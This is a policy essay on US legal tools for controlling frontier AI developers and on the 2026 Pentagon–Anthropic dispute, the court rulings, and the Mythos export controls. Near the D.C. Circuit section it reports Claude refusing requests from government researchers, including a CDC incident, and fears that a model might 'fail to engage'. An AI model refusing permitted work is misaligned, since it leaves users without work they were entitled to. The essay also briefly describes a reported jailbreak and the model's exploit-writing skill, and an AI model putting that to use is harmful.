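The Commerce Department administers export controls, which can hurt a company without depriving the US military of the company's model. They can stop a developer from serving foreign customers and restrict what it shares with foreign nationals on its own staff. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* notes that the administration already imposed them on one frontier developer in 2026, and criticises the administration for giving little justification. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*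 reports that in October Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, vowed to use them and other tools on companies that don't cooperate. Cato complains that no published rule defines cooperation, so a developer can't know in advance what would be enough.

This threat would be more believable against a sole developer than the threat of a designation, because the Pentagon could carry it out and keep using the model. Carrying it out would hurt the military later, when the company had less foreign revenue to spend on its next model.

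### Secrecy orders and classification

The government can also stop a developer from sharing what it knows. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an application kept secret and withhold the patent if a defence agency believes disclosure would harm national security. A developer can avoid this by not applying for a patent, and companies mostly protect weights and training methods as trade secrets. Secrecy orders are not generally public, so outsiders can't easily tell whether an AI developer has received one.

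Classification has a similar gap. Executive Order 13526, the main set of rules for it, covers information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. A model that a company built with its own money falls outside those rules, though the classified work that the company does with it does not. (The Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapons information more strictly.)

The government can't use either power to get a model for the military. Imposing secrecy on a sole developer might even prolong the government's dependence on that company, because potential rivals would learn less from it.

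### Buying shares

A government that can't easily give a company orders can try to own part of it. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* examines three recent examples. The U.S. government took 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, arranged to take 15 per cent of the mining company MP Materials, and obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that gives it a say in decisions such as relocating jobs. Almost no statute expressly authorises these stakes, but several are worded broadly enough not to rule them out. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 may prevent an agency from taking a controlling share without specific approval from Congress. Smaller stakes are hard to challenge in court because a company that agreed to one is unlikely to sue.

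Government stakes in AI developers have so far only been proposed. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reported that Altman had suggested a 5 per cent stake in each leading company. When TIME asked President Trump about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Michael said "I hope not" when asked about government ownership in September, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

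A small stake would not give the military much control. The Intel deal did not include a board seat, and a shareholder with 5 per cent can't rewrite a usage policy. A golden share that let the government veto use restrictions could give it far more control, but the company would have to agree to it. With a sole developer, the government would need only one such deal, though it might be expensive. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion even with competitors, and 5 per cent of that would cost $70 billion.

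The Defense Production Act also lets the government bring competitors together by consent. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that section 708 protects companies from antitrust liability when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president initiated. Trump has used section 708 for munitions and nuclear energy. It could help the government combine several AI developers into a single project. It would be little use to developers that wanted to resist the Pentagon together, because they can't start the process themselves.

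### Taking and seizing

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cited this requirement in response to Senator Bernie Sanders's argument that AI companies stole the work their models learned from and that the public should reclaim it. Compensation for a whole frontier developer would be enormous, especially for a sole developer at the height of its lead. Schneier, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposes nationalising the companies if they fail in the financial markets, when they would presumably be much cheaper.

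The law is less clear on what the government would owe for taking only a copy of the weights or a training method. Trade secrets can count as property, and Musk's company xAI has argued that a California law takes that property without payment by requiring it to disclose information about its training data. In March 2026, a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any trade secrets, but Lawfare expects the argument to come up again.

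The president also needs legal authority to take property, even if the government is willing to pay for it. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, with a steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the government six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from a statute or the Constitution. No statute authorised the seizure, and the president's role as commander in chief did not include the power to seize private property to keep production going. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which has influenced later courts more, that the president's authority is strongest when Congress has approved the action and weakest when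 Congress has opposed it.

*Youngstown* protects a developer from a president acting alone, but not from Congress. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, which Congress allowed to expire in 1953. An older seizure power remains in the law on military conscription. Under *50 U.S.C. § 3816*, the president can order "articles or materials" for the armed forces from anyone who operates a "plant, mine, or other facility", and the government can take possession of the facility if the company refuses to give the order precedence. This power fits a data centre better than a model. A court would have to decide whether weights are "articles or materials", and the power applies only to things that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for military or atomic energy use, which describes a general-purpose AI model poorly.

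Congress could pass a new law, as it has for other industries. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) mentions an 1862 act that let the president seize railways and telegraph lines when public safety required it. If there were only one developer, Congress would have a stronger reason to act, and fewer companies would lobby against the bill.

### Producing the next model

Even a lawful seizure might give the state much less than it wanted. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president impose orders on any capable person or company, but it excludes "contracts of employment". The government can therefore bind a company, but its researchers can still resign.

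The fullest account of what might happen next is an imagined scenario in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab for a few years. The government first obtains an existing model on its own terms. Within three months competitors have overtaken the model, and within a year it may be worse than what capable hobbyists can run at home. The government then forces the lab to retrain a newer model without its refusals, which the lab does, but in twice the usual time. A few senior researchers leave, investors become nervous, and the government has to support the company financially, receiving board seats in return. Security clearances and reporting rules slow the work further, and the state ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

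The argument rests on tacit knowledge. A steel mill keeps working under new management because steelmaking is well understood. According to jhallard, frontier labs have no settled method, and a training run can succeed or fail for reasons that its engineers struggle to explain. Much depends on the judgement of a few people who are used to working together. Many of them are already rich, and California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so they can move to another lab. The best evidence offered is that Meta hired leading researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI on enormous pay packages and still had not caught up with the leaders. That suggests money and talented individuals aren't enough, though Meta may have had other problems.

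The scenario assumes competition between developers. Other companies overtake the captured model, and unhappy staff and customers can move to those companies. If the country had only one developer, the state's copy would remain the best model available until that developer, or a foreign one, built something better. Researchers who objected could quit, emigrate or try to found a new company, but they could not continue the same work at a domestic rival, so compulsion would probably drive fewer of them away. But if compulsion did wreck the company, nobody else in the country could take over, and the military would be left with an ageing model.

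Staff may also lose some of their leverage as labs automate their own research. jhallard points out that a lab is very hard to coerce when it depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, but that one run by 15 executives with mostly automated research would look much more like an ordinary defence contractor, which the government has decades of experience managing. In that case, the state might do best to wait before trying to take control.

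### Chips, cloud providers and power

The state can also put pressure on a developer through the things it depends on. Frontier development requires chips, data centres, electricity and building permits, and many of the researchers need visas. Officials could press chip suppliers to change delivery schedules, or press grid operators and permit offices to favour companies that cooperate. The legal doubts about retraining would hardly arise here, because chips and computing time are ordinary products already on sale, and priority orders cover them much more clearly.

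In November 2026, Pentagon leaders reportedly discussed using the Defense Production Act to press the board of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, to bring back Jensen Huang after he resigned as its head. The Act gives the president no power to appoint a chief executive. But Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* relays a Washington Post report in which one person familiar with the talks said that officials could use the Act to make Nvidia shift production to military projects, which would cut into its profits. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. If the report is right, officials were prepared to use a power over production to get something the Act doesn't provide for, and they could put pressure on an AI developer through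 Nvidia in much the same way.

A government can also put pressure on a developer through cloud companies. A developer that rents its computers depends on its cloud provider, which may have large government contracts and may care more about those than about one customer's usage policy.

If there are several developers, the state can move chips and electricity from a company that resists to one that cooperates, and the military may lose little. With a sole developer, withholding anything slows work on the only frontier model the military could use. The state could give the chips to a new public project instead, but that project would start without the company's staff or their tacit knowledge. One company would certainly be easier to inspect, but officials would have to be more careful about how hard they pressed it.

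## When the military could turn to rivals: the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence so far of what happens when a developer refuses a military that has other suppliers. DeepMind, Google and OpenAI had each limited military use of their AI before then, and later relaxed those limits. Competition, the obvious explanation, fits some of these changes better than others.

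### Earlier limits on military use

In 2014, DeepMind could ask Google for a pledge against military use because its researchers were scarce and other companies were also interested in them. After the sale, DeepMind had no other buyer to turn to. Once ChatGPT appeared, competition with OpenAI drove Google to merge DeepMind with its other main AI group. Google put the resulting models into its ordinary products, which made a special rule for DeepMind's work hard to keep. But a promise from a new owner is fragile, and this one might have lapsed even without rivals.

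Google made its company-wide pledge because thousands of its employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped those exclusions in February 2025. Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, an argument more about rival countries than rival companies. Amazon and Microsoft had been willing to sell to the military all along, so the existence of willing competitors can't explain why Google waited seven years. By 2025 the war in Ukraine had made defence work more respectable, layoffs had weakened the employees' position, and a new administration had just taken office.

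In January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as cybersecurity projects with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. OpenAI arguably had the best model at the time, and no rival was taking military business from it. It therefore seems more likely that OpenAI changed the policy to gain a large new customer than because it feared a competitor.

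### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out a history that the two sides largely agreed on. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

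The usage policy for this work was already looser than the public one, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision. Both restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude Gov, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems.

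In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services, which made it much harder to grant one supplier an exception.

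Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two restrictions on different grounds. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. A better model might remove that objection. On mass surveillance, he argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not limit the Pentagon much. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept these terms.

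### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon objected first to a company having any say over lawful operations. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reported. This objection applies even to narrow restrictions, because someone has to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance or a "fully" autonomous weapon, and a contract gives the supplier a part in that decision.

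Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation could hardly rely on it.

The second objection was about reliability. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin saw no evidence that the company had tried to stop it. Even so, officials began to doubt that Claude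 would work when they needed it. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

The government also argued that ending the Pentagon's own purchases would not be enough to solve the problem, because other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the Pentagon. This is a reasonable concern about any widely used component, but Michael did not mention it in his original memo justifying the designation.

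### The last week of February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "any lawful use". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

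The R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* points out that these threats contradict each other as assessments of Claude. They make more sense as bargaining tactics, because the Pentagon depended on Claude that week but could expect to replace it within months.

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that it "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that period.

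Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This ban went far beyond the Pentagon's own purchases, because the large cloud companies and chip suppliers that a frontier developer needs also sell to the military. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed the ban.

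### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI, which said it had the same red lines as Anthropic, reached its "all lawful purposes" agreement within hours. The two companies' contracts differ most over lawful uses that cross one of those lines. Such a use would put the Pentagon in breach of Anthropic's terms but probably not of OpenAI's, although OpenAI's classifier might still block the request.

OpenAI therefore formally gave up more but kept more practical control, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on Claude Gov. The value of that control depends on what the classifier blocks. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", though as Anthropic's CEO he was not a neutral judge.

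In May the Pentagon announced deals with other companies, and with each one it had less reason to make an exception for Anthropic.

The talks with Anthropic still continued for a few days. R Street cites an Axios report that Michael was on the phone offering the company a deal while Hegseth was posting about the designation. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal papers, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

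### The designation

Hegseth designated Anthropic under both available laws, section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to Lawfare, the government had publicly used these powers only once before, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. That order covered only contracts with the intelligence agencies. No American company was known to have been designated before.

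The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One of its partners switched to a competing model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

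Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the measures before her. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges thought that financial harm to one company mattered less than the risk of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, MeriTalk reported.

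### The California ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She read section 3252, which refers to sabotage by "an adversary", as covering covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a negotiation.

The Pentagon's technical case had also narrowed. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. After the company submitted evidence that it had no such access, the government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Hegseth had made procedural errors too, including failing to explain to Congress why milder measures would not be enough.

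On the First Amendment, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's measures, and whether it would have taken them anyway. She noted that Hegseth's post attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology", and that Michael's memo listed the company's hostile conduct "through the press" among the reasons it had become a greater risk. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude's use had been in place for two years while officials praised the model. She concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic to make a public example of it, and had violated its right to due process by giving it no chance to respond first.

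Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Her ruling protects a developer from punishment for what it says, but gives it no right to keep the military as a customer on its own terms.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Anthropic argued the words around "manipulate" imply a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed and considered it manipulation to train Claude to refuse certain tasks, however good the company's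 reasons. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of section 3252, which has different wording.

The majority also gave the government considerable latitude. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and held that courts should resolve ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved.

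As evidence of the risk, the majority cited the disagreement over the overseas operation and Claude's refusal of requests from researchers at a government agency. Lin's order describes a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix it. That incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov. Katsas had a stronger argument about later versions, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*: Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training, so a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". The Pentagon's testing reduces that risk, but no test can cover every situation in which a model might refuse.

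The majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but saw no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. In the passages reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas points out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding and still won the $200 million agreement. The Pentagon went on negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

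The two courts drew opposite conclusions about motive from much the same events. Lin is right that Anthropic's restrictions had not changed, but Hegseth's January order had changed the Pentagon's requirements. Katsas explains well why the Pentagon would stop using Claude. He does much less to explain why Hegseth tried to stop unrelated companies from dealing with Anthropic, an order that Lin reviewed and the D.C. Circuit did not.

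Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the Act to deal with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not reach the First Amendment question.

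Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the government could now designate a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills, or a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection. The logistics example seems far-fetched because the Act concerns information technology, but the cloud example is much more plausible. OpenAI could have a similar problem, since its classifier and any refusals it trains into its model would presumably count as manipulation. The Pentagon has agreed to those safeguards, but a later defence secretary might object to them.

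### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's argument that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

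Full-court rehearings are rare, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think this one has better prospects than most, given the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

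For now, Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies, but the Pentagon can keep it out of defence work. Mondaq explains that the ban applies to work on particular Pentagon contracts, so a defence contractor may still use Claude elsewhere in its business. The Pentagon had set a 30 September deadline for ending all its activities with Anthropic. By 19 October, according to Steptoe, it had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

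### What the rivals changed

The bargaining account predicts that the Pentagon would leave Anthropic, since suppliers with comparable models had accepted the Pentagon's terms. It also allows for the delay while the Pentagon replaced Claude on its classified systems. Hegseth's remark about other vendors was therefore a believable threat, and the Pentagon carried it out.

Anthropic's survival fits the account too, because income from civilian customers made it possible for the company to refuse the Pentagon. The government told Lin that its measures had done little harm, since Anthropic's revenue and valuation had grown during 2026. She gave this argument little weight because her own injunction had blocked most of the measures from late March. The injunction protected Anthropic's civilian income, so it is hard to tell how the company would have fared if its cloud providers had had to choose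 between it and the Pentagon.

The simple version of the account does not predict that the government would do more than leave Anthropic. In the worked example, a military that can turn to a close rival gains nothing by using force. Amodei had offered to help with the move, so the Pentagon did not need a designation for a smooth transition.

The designation could have been meant to pressure Anthropic into returning on the Pentagon's terms, and Michael's email of 4 March suggests that he was still trying to get it to do so. Nash's theory of threats allows for this. But Hegseth had announced that his decision was final, which gave Anthropic less reason to concede. The designation could also have been a warning to the labs that were still negotiating. Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic fits that explanation, although she thought they were punishing its public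 criticism rather than its position on the contract. If the Pentagon wanted to deter other companies, the presence of rivals made punishing Anthropic more useful, because there were other suppliers to deter and the Pentagon could do without Anthropic.

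## When one company was ahead: Claude Mythos and Washington's response

In February 2026 the Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other companies sold comparable models. Less than six weeks after Hegseth announced the designation, this was no longer true in cyberattack and defence, a field that militaries care about a great deal. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company decided not to put it on general sale. Anthropic was not a sole developer, since OpenAI and Google still had frontier models, but between April and July it came closer to being one in this field than any company had before.

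### What Mythos Preview could do

An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the weakness to make the program do something its owner never intended. Earlier models were already good at finding weaknesses. According to Anthropic, its older model Claude Opus 4.6 almost never produced a working exploit by itself, but engineers with no security training could ask Mythos Preview for one and have it by the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as one of Anthropic's main reasons for holding the model back.

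Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound formidable, but outside testers mostly agreed that it was. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. The network had no active defenders and there were no penalties for setting off alarms, so the Institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system.

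The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Both estimates are uncertain, with ranges of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

Those benchmarks mostly measure exploit writing. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding vulnerabilities. In May, 21 major organisations recorded more than three times as many serious vulnerabilities as in a typical month of 2025. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free usage for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a code library that people had already checked thoroughly, Mythos Preview found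 a single minor flaw.

### The NSA and the White House

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations but named only 12 of them. According to the sources for Axios' *Scoop*, one of the others was the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency within the Defense Department. At the time, the department was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. One source said other parts of the department were also using the model.

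Axios could not establish how the NSA used Mythos. Most organisations with access searched their own systems for weaknesses. In an opinion piece for Persuasion, Andrea Miotti quotes the agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, as confirming that the model needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". The quotation is second-hand and Miotti campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so some caution is warranted. If it is accurate, the NSA had a strong reason to use Mythos rather than wait for a supplier the Pentagon preferred.

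Civilian agencies wanted the model as well. Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and both sides called the meeting productive. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quotes an official who complained that Anthropic was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government" but conceded that the approach was working. Another official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic. The Energy Department worries about attacks on the power grid and the Treasury about attacks on banks, and neither has much need for autonomous weapons.

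Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reported that the White House had once considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from the government altogether, but was now discussing one that might offer a way out of the dispute. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said that agencies look for exceptions when they don't want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

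### The two use restrictions

None of this changed the terms that Anthropic and the Pentagon had fought over. During the spring talks, Anthropic still refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon still demanded use for "all lawful purposes". One official told Axios that there was progress with the White House but not with the Pentagon. Hegseth later told Congress that "an ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic and should not have sole say over what the military does. Anthropic's refusal was still before the D.C. Circuit in September.

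Anthropic therefore neither gave up its restrictions nor got the Pentagon to accept them, so the episode is limited evidence about military use. The NSA did use a leading model from a developer with a usage policy, but nobody has published the terms. Neither restriction applies to searching one's own networks for weaknesses, and Anthropic's policy for government customers already allowed foreign intelligence work and offensive cyber operations. In the terms of the worked example, the restricted model was probably worth about as much to the NSA as an unrestricted one, so the NSA and Anthropic had no reason to dispute the restrictions. A real test would need a company with a similar lead in something like choosing targets, where a restriction would make the model much less useful to the military.

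The Pentagon also had little need to give way. Anthropic led in one field, and for everything else the department could use models from OpenAI, Google and others on its own terms. The lawsuits also made a compromise harder. Government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic's restrictions made it a security risk, and that would have been hard to keep arguing if Hegseth had accepted the restrictions in exchange for Mythos. A sole developer that had not already sued its customer might have won more concessions.

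### The export-control order

In June the government, which had been negotiating for its own access, also restricted everyone else's. That month Anthropic released Mythos 5, a slightly stronger version, to selected users, and Fable 5, which had the same underlying capabilities but more safeguards, to the public. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department.

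Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, presumably including Mythos Preview, so the NSA could have kept a model nearly as good as the one the government had just taken off the market.

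Officials feared a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. Anthropic, which was defending its own product, replied that the method in question amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. If Anthropic was right, the demonstration that prompted the order involved no ability unique to its models. Officials may have been more worried about what else a jailbreak could unlock, since Fable 5 was built on the same capabilities as Mythos 5.

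The legal basis was weak in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, or treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of remote software, and a bill in Congress would give it the power it now assumed it had. The department relied on its authority to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither had ever been the basis for a licence requirement covering all foreigners worldwide.

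An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. In a letter on 26 June, the department let it supply Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners, though Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not change the controls on Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and users regained access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes two and a half weeks of talks with no established rules.

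To end the freeze, Anthropic offered to cooperate more closely with the government. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the company committed to give federal testers new models before release, have its staff work on the government's security concerns, and develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. None of these commitments concerned surveillance or weapons. Bove also points out that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing, and that investors would not like a company whose products the government could switch off at will. A company that wasn't planning to go public might have held out longer, or gone to court as Anthropic had in March.

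### Whether the government requisitioned the decision

Mallaby thinks the government had already taken control of the model's release. In Ferriss's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, he says that once officials saw how powerful Mythos was, they "essentially requisitioned from Anthropic the decision making authority over who gets it when". He was apparently speaking in May, before the export-control order, since he says Mythos had come out about a month earlier.

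The evidence from before June supports a weaker claim, that Anthropic consulted officials and sometimes gave way to them. The Wall Street Journal reported that the government opposed giving Mythos to more companies because it thought Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Anthropic denied the shortage and told Axios that it was discussing additional users with the government. But Anthropic had restricted the model on its own initiative. On 2 June it announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to the copy of its home page in Robelk1's *Fable 5 is nothing besides expensive loops*. It also turned down a request from officials to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove. The request suggests that officials did not yet control the decision.

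"Requisitioned" fits the June order much better. For eighteen days Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's consent to offer Fable 5 to the world, and the department decided through exemptions who got Mythos 5. But the government gained only a veto over release. It did not obtain the weights, make Anthropic supply anyone or remove a use restriction. Being able to stop a company from selling a model to others does not let a military use that model as it likes.

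Some of that veto seems to have remained after the order ended. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If the report is right, Mallaby was premature rather than wrong.

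### OpenAI's restricted launch

OpenAI was behind Anthropic in cyberattack capability, but the government soon limited its next release too. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies received GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

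Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. Axios later wrote that OpenAI had agreed in the hope of avoiding Anthropic's fate. That is plausible, though by then OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, so its cooperation began before the order. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House had cleared a general release for 9 July.

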